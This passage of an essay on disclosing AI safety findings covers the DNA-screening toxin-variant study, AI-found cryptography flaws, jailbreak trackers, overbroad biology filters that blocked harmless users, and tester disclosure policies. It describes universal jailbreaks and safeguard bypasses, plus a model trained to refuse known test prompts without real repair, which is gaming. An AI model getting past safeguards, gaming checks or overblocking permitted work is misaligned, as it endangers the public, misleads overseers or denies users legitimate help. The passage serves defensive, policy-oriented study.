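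The advice is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, meaning specific details that create risk if they spread, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a weapon's blueprint. The advice would be just as dangerous if the company deleted the model the same day.

The news that a chatbot can give such advice is closer to an idea hazard, a general idea that creates risk even without the details. Bostrom points out that showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed at it. A developer can retrain the model or take it offline, but people will still know that such a model can exist. The news may also be an attention hazard. An attacker has many ways to do harm and must work out which are worth trying, so a report that singles out one microbe can help even if every fact in it is already public.

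A jailbreak prompt is also specific data, but it is dangerous only while it still works on some model. If the developer blocks it, it loses most of its value unless it works on a rival's model or helps someone find a variant. Coordinated disclosure therefore suits jailbreaks much better than dangerous recipes, which no developer can make harmless.

Bostrom classifies the possible harms without estimating how common they are or comparing them with the benefits of openness, so calling a finding an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the information is valuable.

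### The DNA-screening study

The best-documented biological case involved all three kinds of information. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each request for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a known toxin so that the software would not recognize it.

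Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated variants of the toxin ricin on a computer and tested the screening with the leaders of DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes the variants as passing through existing filters undetected. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report more cautiously in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that some of the tools they tested could not detect such variants reliably. The work was computer-based, so it doesn't establish how many of the variants would have been poisonous.

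Horvitz prepared the first paper for a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, attended and advised against distributing it, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The team kept the work confidential while it developed fixes. Wittmann and colleagues posted their report online in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025.

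Before going public, the researchers had to decide whom they could safely tell. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, gave them a rough rule that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. The rule makes sense as a way to limit the added risk of a leak, since such people would learn little they couldn't find out alone. But it doesn't test for good intentions, and it implies that a capable stranger might already have found the gap.

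Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff about how they handle software flaws that have no patch yet. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with partners to develop tests and repairs. The researchers would have published long before the repairs were ready if they had followed a 90-day deadline like the one Project Zero has used for software.

After the repairs, the screening tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to keep the toxin's function. A supplier that had not installed the repair would miss more of them. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised the harder problem of predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet. These aren't on any list of toxins, so screening software can't compare orders with them.

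The repairs were made to the screening software rather than the AI design tools. The tools were open source, so nobody could have recalled the copies in circulation. Repairing the screening software was possible because a would-be attacker normally has to order DNA from a supplier, which can check the order. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, there may be no such supplier to check the next step.

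### Tiered access to the data

After the screening software was patched, the researchers still had sensitive designs and code. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint.

The researchers published the paper but entrusted the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage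 an information hazard.

The arrangement improves on the closed biology bounties because the company whose researchers made the discovery doesn't decide alone who may examine it, and because there are provisions for releasing material once the risk subsides. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment so that the program won't close when a grant runs out. IBBIS isn't fully independent, since Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS is one of the study's authors and Microsoft pays for the program, but sceptical scientists can apply to check the work.

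Someone without an affiliation would probably struggle to get access. That may be acceptable for toxin designs, which few amateurs need, but it would be harder to justify for a description of how a chatbot's safeguards failed, because amateurs find many of those failures.

Tiered access to the data also doesn't limit the design tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers for these as well, with access depending on how risky each tool is. That could work for a new tool on its developer's own servers, but it would come too late for one people have already downloaded.

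### The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012

More than a decade earlier, biologists had tried and failed to publish results without methods. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another.

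In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that both journals publish the general conclusions and leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Supporters of this advice thought the details could help someone start a pandemic. Opponents replied that laboratories tracking bird flu needed to know which changes to look for, and that the work showed governments the threat was real.

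The compromise was to give the full papers only to scientists and health officials who needed them, but no system existed for this. Someone would have had to choose the recipients, settle the legal terms across many countries and stop hundreds of people from passing the details on. In February 2012 a meeting of mostly flu experts at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

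The months of delay gave officials time to think about laboratory safety but didn't produce a repair comparable to the DNA-screening patches. The dispute also created an attention hazard, because more people probably learned of the idea from headlines about research too dangerous to print than would have from the papers alone.

IBBIS now provides roughly the system that was missing in 2012, but for a smaller and less urgent dataset. Setting it up took time, and the Microsoft team could choose when to publish its study. A tester whose finding has already reached the newspapers may not be able to choose the timing.

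### Cryptography findings, published and unpublished

AI companies announced four sets of cryptography findings in 2026 and handled them very differently. In March, Google published a result without its method. Anthropic published two other sets with their methods, but in December Anthropic and OpenAI withheld most of what they knew.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that one of the company's models had found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a future US standard for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic told HAWK's developers first, gave advance copies to government and industry partners, and had outside academics check the results.

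On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind a leading type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG also released its own assessment on 30 November.

The main result is a method by which a quantum computer could solve some lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which could easily alarm a reader who saw only the headline. For a problem of size *n*, the running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), much more slowly than 2^*n*. If the running time were exactly *n*^(log₂ *n*), doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply it by about 130,000, whereas a running time of 2^*n* would be multiplied by a 78-digit number.

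CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack doesn't break the two US standards built on such lattices. Both keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, while the attack's advantage appears as *n* grows. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards this way. It expects someone to improve the attack soon but can't yet tell whether the improvements will matter in practice.

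Because the full method was public, others could check these conclusions. The next day, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised engineers on behalf of the security firm Trail of Bits and agreed that the results did not break lattice-based encryption. Publication also lets attackers try to improve the method, but they would still need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Because the risk was low, little can be learned from this case about what to do when a working attack is possible.

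The findings disclosed in December were more serious. On 2 December US agencies said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but gave no details. It wasn't clear at first whether they meant the lattice papers, but the next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they did not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

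On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods.

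There is a good case for withholding the methods, because publishing them in full now could give attackers years to use them. Nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics, so organizations have to replace the affected encryption everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the US government has given its agencies until 2035.

But secrecy may not last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They announced that the weaknesses exist, which encouraged everyone to switch sooner but also showed rivals that a search would be worthwhile. The companies accepted an idea hazard to reduce the harm from a data hazard. That seems the right choice if the warning speeds up the switch, because a capable foreign laboratory would probably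 have been looking anyway.

The partial disclosure also caused confusion. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by company employees and alarmed talk among cryptographers in the preceding weeks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. One statement on 2 December distinguishing the new discoveries from the lattice papers would have prevented some of the confusion without revealing a method.

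### Whether results can be published without methods

Outsiders can't check the December claims and have to rely on the word of two companies and of government agencies. One of those agencies, the US National Security Agency, also breaks foreign codes, so it has its own reasons for secrecy. The NCSC's confirmation makes the claims somewhat more credible, although the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

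Google had tried a more ambitious approach in March 2026. It announced that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had thought, but kept the algorithm secret. To show that it had one, it published a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince people mathematically that a claim is true without revealing why. *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, by Bischoff, reports that a team led by Ryan found that the proof system would also accept false claims. For instance, someone could use it to "prove" that an algorithm would break the encryption without performing a kind of operation it needed to work.

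Google corrected the proof in mid-April. The flaw meant that the proof hadn't established that Google's algorithm was real, not that the algorithm was fake. Outsiders found the flaw because they could examine the proof system, so even a secret result needs a public way of checking it. The algorithm also stayed secret for only a few days.

A corrected proof of this kind might work for other findings that a computer can check, such as a program that breaks a cipher. It would be much harder to use for a claim that a chatbot gave useful help with a biological weapon, because a person has to judge whether the advice was accurate and whether it went beyond what a search engine offers.

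Evaluators can publish a chatbot's scores and keep the questions private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often jailbreak attacks get past 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, its researchers got past the biology safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 2.9% of single attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries on the first model and 11 on the second.

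Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in the data companies use to train new models. A model that had seen them might refuse those particular questions without being any safer. This would be a good reason for secrecy even if the questions contained no weapons information that could help terrorists.

Readers of the tracker can compare models tested by the same organization, see whether a company's newer models do better, and look for large disagreements with other evaluators. They can also check some of the arithmetic. Gray Swan, for example, reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts for one group of 26 models in its public competitions, which does come to 2.8%.

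They have to trust Gray Swan about the rest, including whether the questions are really dangerous, whether they cover the right subjects, and whether a "break" produced correct information or errors stated confidently. A developer that disputes its score, and any outside scientist asked to settle the dispute, would need to see at least some of the questions. Gray Swan's independence policy and published general methods help, but they don't let anyone repeat the tests.

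The scores also measure only how easily someone can get past the safeguards. A strong model that rarely fails may reveal more dangerous information than a weak one that fails often. To judge the danger, readers need separate evidence of what the model can do, and they often depend on its developer for that evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company's own assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology. The company did not publish the details needed to check this finding.

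Researchers can publish results without methods, but such results serve mainly as warnings and comparisons. They can help readers decide which model to buy or whether to replace some encryption. Other scientists can't build on them, and readers who distrust the publisher have little reason to believe them.

### The legal risk of holding a dangerous answer

A tester who asks for evidence of a dangerous ability may receive text that is risky to keep. Bostrom uses the term "knowing-too-much hazard" for cases where possessing information makes someone a target, and a tester with a working recipe could become a target for both thieves and the police.

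An honest tester in the United States is fairly safe from prosecution for the text of a model's answer alone. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the sender intends them for a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. A tester who reports an answer to the developer has neither that intent nor that knowledge. A tester who posts it publicly also lacks that intent in most cases, but might have to explain this to investigators.

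British law is stricter about possession. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, it can be an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without any plan to use it. A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and since 2019 the Act has named academic research and journalism as examples. A hobbyist who tests chatbots could still argue that safety testing is a reasonable excuse, but would be less certain to succeed.

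Export rules can also apply to information. In 2012 the Dutch government required Fouchier to get a licence before sending the revised flu paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest. US rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, but they generally exempt published information. Disclosing a finding privately, though more cautious, might therefore carry more legal risk than publishing it. Whether a chatbot's answer would count as controlled technology is unclear and probably depends on how specific the answer is.

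A company's legal safe harbor can't remove any of these risks, but the company could reduce them by telling testers when to stop and quickly taking custody of the model's answer.

### The cost to ordinary biologists

Developers can also respond to a dangerous ability by blocking a whole subject, and most of the people they block are harmless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and had a weaker model answer them instead.

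Anthropic knew that Claude Fable 5's biology filters would frustrate honest users but thought the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filters and some sessions stopped mid-task.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The change should mostly help people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

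These subjects are hard to separate from weapons work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. As with hacking requests, a filter can't reliably distinguish honest users from attackers. Anthropic has since introduced a verification program that loosens restrictions on some of its models for life scientists, which should help those who can prove what they do.

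Cryptographers may face similar limits. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the two companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) also describes restrictions on access to cryptographic research. Yet cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying to break them. CIRG has asked the companies to share what their models tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort went into each. A list of failed attacks would give outside researchers some of what the new restrictions take away, and would be much safer to publish than a successful attack.

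## Disclosure rules that could contain the risks

A tester can accept that some details should stay secret without letting the developer decide everything else. Several organizations have written or proposed rules that protect testers and allow publication under certain conditions. The rules differ on who should receive a report, who decides what becomes public, and what happens when a developer does nothing.

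### A 60-day limit and its exceptions

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has one of the most detailed policies, its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* dated 27 August 2026. Transluce aims to warn developers about serious flaws before the public hears of them, where a warning is likely to reduce harm, while keeping its freedom to publish.

Transluce treats security vulnerabilities very differently from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also meaningfully increase malicious people's ability to cause concrete harm in the near term, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Ordinary hacking flaws generally qualify, as do a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and some weaknesses that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

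Most other problems with a model's conduct are behavioural flaws. Transluce's examples include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and a model's awareness that someone is testing it. If a chatbot kept praising users' terrible business plans, Transluce might publish at once, because customers could choose a better product and criminals would learn nothing useful.

For a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, Transluce will generally wait no longer than 60 days after notifying the developer before publishing. They can agree to a longer wait if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. The limit is shorter than the usual 90 days in the 2024 safe harbor draft, but longer than the 30 or 45 days that Anthropic aims to give other companies for bugs in their software. Behavioural flaws have no set period. Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice, considering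 whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether keeping the flaw secret would protect anyone in the meantime.

Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires that a fix exist. On a strict reading, the 60-day limit would therefore not apply to a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, even though it is more worrying than one with an easy fix. Transluce probably doesn't intend this, since it lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. In Anthropic's draft severity scale, by contrast, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise a jailbreak's rating. Transluce could solve this problem by applying the limit to every severe jailbreak and publishing less about those without a fix.

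When Transluce reasonably believes that a vulnerability affects other systems, it may also tell their developers and the platforms that host the affected model, but it has not promised to.

The information-hazard exception lets Transluce withhold anything that would foreseeably do more harm than good if published, such as specific details for making a chemical or biological weapon. Transluce considers the exception especially relevant to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It can still give the developer more detail than the public.

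Transluce may also hold back some of its working prompts to check the developer's repair. Suppose it has 50 prompts that exploit the same weakness and sends the developer 40. The developer might train the model to refuse those 40 without fixing the weakness. Transluce would find this out by testing the other ten.

Transluce does not promise advance notice to developers who retaliate against testers or who lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This gives companies a practical reason to protect testers, but it could harm their users and the wider public if a jailbreak became public before a fix. A week's notice instead of 60 days would still penalize an uncooperative company, with less risk to everyone else than no notice. Transluce also does not define "reasonable." It is unclear, for instance, whether Anthropic's bug bounty policy would qualify, since Anthropic remains the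 sole judge of good faith.

The exception for binding agreements may be the easiest to abuse. When Transluce evaluates a system under privileged access, the developer's terms may prevent it from following its own policy. Transluce promises to try to keep to the policy's spirit, but a developer worried about the 60-day limit could still offer inside access in return for silence. At a minimum, Transluce could insist on the right to disclose whether missing material significantly affected its findings, a right METR negotiated with Anthropic.

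### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed its policy to satisfy AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during these evaluations. Because the policy is public, developers know in advance what an evaluator will do, and others can check afterwards whether the evaluator followed it.

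Evaluators that follow AEF-1 can still word their exceptions differently. SecureBio, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also follows the standard but has a more specific test for hazardous information. It withholds material that is in BioTIER's refusal set, or that it judges hazardous after consulting academics, civil society and governments. (Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest BioTIER as a standard for grading jailbreaks.) An outsider can check a decision against a list more easily than against Transluce's general weighing of harm and benefit, although no such list may exist for many of the subjects Transluce studies.

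SecureBio also does not let developers redact its results to hide poor performance, and it says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. It does withhold protected intellectual property, which a developer might try to define too broadly.

AEF-1 is a standard for organized evaluators, so it neither restrains someone who anonymously posts a jailbreak prompt on X nor protects a hobbyist who reports one carefully.

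### Who should receive the report

A tester with a good disclosure policy still has to find everyone who needs the report. In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to do this. The tester would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report, and the center would send it to the developers, data providers and others able to act on it. They argue that this would help because companies build one another's models into their products, often without the public knowing, so a tester can't list every product a flaw affects.

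Longpre and Appel also want each developer to run its own reporting program, in which testers could discuss the repair with the company anonymously. Developers would promise not to take legal action against testers without evidence that they had broken the developer's rules. This wording favours testers, since suspicion of bad faith would not be enough.

FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Longpre and others released in July 2026, puts part of this proposal into practice. As Longpre and colleagues describe it, the tester first states on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the tester to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise the tester answers at least six questions, and up to 30 if they want to give more detail.

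The software suggests recipients based on the tester's answers, but the tester makes the final choice and can simply download the report. FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch, and Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organizations. A developer who receives a report has no duty to act on it.

A tester can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform run by CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and an AI security team at the same institute review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public reference number and issue a note about it, as they do for software. If a developer has not replied to the tester, a well-known institution would then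 also be contacting it about the flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a more specialized organization for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak against a common rubric with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. A limited embargo would give the developers time to fix the problem. The organization would then help the finder publish and receive credit, along with a bounty funded by the participating developers.

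It would also publish statistics on how common and severe each model's jailbreaks were, and how long each developer took to fix them. These statistics might do more good than the individual disclosures, since they would expose a slow developer without revealing any prompts. The bounty money is a weakness, because a developer who disliked its grades could threaten to stop paying. Fixing contributions several years in advance would weaken that threat.

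Such an organization would take time to set up, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list changes that developers could make immediately. Besides narrower NDAs, they want companies to share more jailbreak data with each other and run year-round reporting programs that cover many kinds of harm. Developers would publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, and a finder who disagreed with a grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. A company could still overrule the expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published figures.

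### The government clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to form a similarly named "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Security Agency, CISA and other officials. It has a different purpose, which is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order does not mention jailbreaks.

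The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and announced that it was already receiving vulnerability reports. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day.

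The order gives testers no legal protection. In it, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally, with no exception for research, though the Justice Department's good-faith policy is separate. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, advised organizations to consider confidentiality, contracts and the possible regulatory use of their information before sharing it, at least until the government issued guidance.

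Gold Eagle sends selected reports to VINCE, so a jailbreak submitted through FLARE-AI could go to the same analysts as a serious bug in banking software. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, as saying that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts to handle a program of this size. Reports could wait for weeks or months. Moussouris also doubts that the Treasury has the relationships with researchers and vendors that this work requires.

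Even a small shortage of analysts could make a 60-day disclosure deadline ineffective. If a coordinator receives 100 reports a week but can review only 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After about 34 weeks, the backlog is roughly 690 reports, and a new one waits more than 60 days before anyone reads it. If the deadline runs from submission, the tester could publish before the developer has heard of the flaw. If it runs from the day the developer is notified, a slow coordinator can delay publication indefinitely.

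A coordinator could avoid both problems by forwarding the most serious reports within a few days, before it has finished grading them. The deadline would then start when the developer received each report.

### When the developer does nothing

| Arrangement | Who receives the report | Who decides on publication | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's policy | The developer, and possibly others affected | Transluce | Transluce generally publishes within 60 days, minus hazardous details |
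| Disclosure Coordination Center (proposed) | The center, then everyone able to act | Presumably the center, with the tester | Other recipients can still act |
| FLARE-AI | Whoever the tester chooses | The tester; CERT/CC for its own notes | The tester can publish or turn to CERT/CC |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's organization (proposed) | The organization, then affected developers and governments | The organization and the finder | The embargo ends, and the delay shows in the statistics |
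| Anthropic's Fable 5 program | Anthropic | The finder, once Anthropic agrees on timing | The finder waits or breaks the terms |
| Gold Eagle | The clearinghouse, then sometimes CERT/CC | Unclear, except for cases CERT/CC coordinates | The clearinghouse cannot order a fix |

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open in most respects, but it gives finders no set date on which they may publish, so they depend on Anthropic to agree to one. Anthropic has some reason to answer quickly because it has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It also said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock.

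Anthropic's general bug bounty shows how such terms could allow stalling. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but it asks the finder to tell nobody else about the vulnerability until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. If the Fable 5 program works the same way, Anthropic gives itself more time than it gives the makers of other software. Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than bugs, so a longer deadline is justified, but there should still be one.

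A deadline can only force publication, and the developer may still not fix the flaw. The threat of publication is also weaker when everyone knows that the tester will never release a dangerous prompt. A developer may still dislike being publicly linked to an unfixed universal jailbreak, particularly if its customers include banks or governments. A developer that doesn't care about its reputation will respond only to a regulator, and none of these arrangements includes one.

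### How the rules can fail

| Rule | Objection it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Developers can bury private reports | The date arrives before a fix, or repeated extensions allow stalling |
| Staged detail: results first, methods later | People who could never find a jailbreak could copy it | Someone leaks the method, or the summary gives it away |
| Severity threshold | Rules made for weapons would silence trivial findings | The developer chooses a convenient grade |
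| Neutral coordinator | Testers must contact many companies, which judge their own flaws | Reports pile up, or attackers steal them |
| Hazard exception | Some findings are dangerous even in a careful report | Developers apply it to almost everything |
| Appeal | Nobody has settled what good faith means, and companies judge their critics | The appeal takes too long, or the reviewer depends on the company |

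None of these rules keeps out an impostor, which is a job for identity checks and account monitoring.

A coordinator's collection of unfixed flaws would be worth stealing. In Cybersecurity Dive, Moussouris calls centralized unpatched vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries" because an attacker could break into one database instead of more than a thousand projects and companies. Longpre and colleagues recognize the danger, and FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. But the reports still accumulate wherever testers send them, including in VINCE.

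A coordinator needs the full prompt only while it is grading a jailbreak or warning other developers. Once the developers have fixed the flaw, the coordinator could delete the prompt and keep a hash, a short code computed from the text. Nobody could practically reconstruct a long prompt from a good hash, but a tester who kept the original could show that it produces the same code, and so prove what they reported and when. A thief would then get only the prompts from unresolved cases. Those are the most valuable ones, so the coordinator would still need strong security and a small staff with access.

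If the same severity grade determines both how urgently a flaw is handled and whether it stays secret, it also discourages developers from understating the danger. A low grade makes the model look safe, but if testers may publish low-grade findings almost immediately, a developer that tells customers a jailbreak is trivial can't also insist that the finder keep it confidential. Developers could still manipulate the grade somewhat, since they might accept quick publication of a harmless-looking summary. The finder should therefore be able to appeal for a higher or lower grade.

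If the deadline pauses whenever somebody appeals, a developer can stall by appealing every grade. It would be better to let the deadline keep running unless the independent expert orders a short pause for a stated reason.

The hazard exception is the hardest rule to limit, because any jailbreak of a capable model could help somebody do harm. The safest limit is to apply it only to particular details, so that a company could withhold a prompt or a recipe but not the fact that its safeguards failed. For rare findings, such as a new way to cause a pandemic, even revealing the subject may be dangerous. A panel independent of the developer should decide whether to withhold them, and review each decision after a fixed period. Tiered access, like the system that holds the DNA-screening data, would let independent scientists check claims that the public can't.

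### Three invented findings

The following cases show how these rules might work together. The dates are suggestions, apart from the 60 days, which come from Transluce's policy.

| | Narrow bypass of a hosted model | Universal biological jailbreak of a hosted model | Safeguard failure in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told on day 0 | The developer | The developer, the coordinator and a government testing body | The developer and the coordinator |
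| Told within a week | Nobody else | Other developers whose models could give similar help | Hosting platforms and known product makers |
| Publication | Day 14 | When the fix is confirmed, or day 60 at the latest unless extended | Day 30 |
| Made public | The method and a comparison with weaker models | That the jailbreak exists, its grade and whether it is fixed; the type of method after a fix | The affected versions, the kind of harm and useful precautions |
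| Withheld | Nothing, unless the method proves more dangerous | The prompts and the model's answers | The working prompts, if the harm is serious |

In the first case, a tester gets a hosted chatbot to point out a mistake in a short program, although the chatbot's filter should have blocked the request. The tester gives the same task to three weaker models, and all three find the mistake. On Anthropic's draft scale, the capability gain is zero. Under Transluce's policy, the bypass is not a security vulnerability because it gives an attacker no meaningful uplift.

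The tester sends the developer the prompt and the comparison. The developer then has two weeks to show the coordinator that the same technique unlocks something worse, which the tester may have missed by trying only one task. The developer has to demonstrate this, because if a claim were enough, it could delay any embarrassing post. If it succeeds, the finding gets a higher grade and a longer deadline. If it doesn't reply, the tester publishes everything on day 14.

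The comparison should appear next to the prompt so readers can see how little the bypass adds. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic itself provided such a comparison, and it came late. An earlier comparison from someone else would have given officials better evidence, though it might not have changed the government's decision.

If the bug in the program is real and was previously unknown, the tester should also report it to the program's maintainers. The bug has its own deadline, and it is the only part of these three findings that Gold Eagle was designed to handle.

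The second tester finds a prompt that gets a hosted model to answer a wide range of questions about dangerous pathogens. They stop once they have enough answers to show that the jailbreak is universal. They send the prompt to the developer through a secure channel and tell it where to find the answers in its logs, so they don't have to email dangerous text. The coordinator and the government testing body at first receive only a description with the hazardous parts removed.

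The coordinator should ask other developers to try the prompt on their own models. If the tester tried it on those models instead, every success would leave another set of dangerous answers on the tester's computer. Each company that receives the prompt could leak it, so the coordinator should leave out those whose models are too weak to give similar help.

If the developer announces a fix on day 40, the tester checks it with prompts they withheld. If those prompts also fail to trigger the flaw, the tester can publish the grade, the time the developer took, and a general description of the technique, as long as no other developer is still working on the same flaw. If the first developer needs longer and can show real progress, the coordinator could extend the deadline once by 30 days.

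The decision is much harder if the developer has done nothing by day 60. If a public warning said that the model has an open universal jailbreak for biology, attackers would learn that it is worth searching for. They would still have to find it, though, and customers and officials could press the developer to act. Publishing the prompt would remove the attackers' main obstacle. The exposure calculation is also least favorable to publication in such cases.

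The coordinator should give the government a last chance to intervene privately, then publish the warning without the prompt. This compromise is uncomfortable, but permanent silence would let the developer avoid consequences by ignoring its email.

In the third case, a tester finds that an open-weight model stops refusing to write fraudulent emails when asked in a certain way. Copies already downloaded can't feasibly be fixed, so on a strict reading of Transluce's definition this would be a behavioural flaw, and Transluce would decide case by case whether to give notice.

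Notice is still worthwhile because other people can act on it. A platform that hosts the model can add a filter, and a company that has built a customer service tool on it can switch to another model. Thirty days should be enough for most of them. A longer delay would achieve little, since no patch is coming for the downloaded copies and their users need to know about the flaw. The tester also has to tell many more people than in the second case, so the flaw is harder to keep secret for long.

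Skilled attackers may gain very little from the prompt, because someone with the model's files can retrain it to stop refusing. Unskilled attackers could gain more, since copying a sentence is much easier than retraining a model. If the failure helps people write fraudulent emails, the tester could publish the general method on day 30 and share the exact prompts with researchers who ask. If it gave useful help with a biological weapon, the prompts should stay private indefinitely, even though the developer has no more work to do on the old version.
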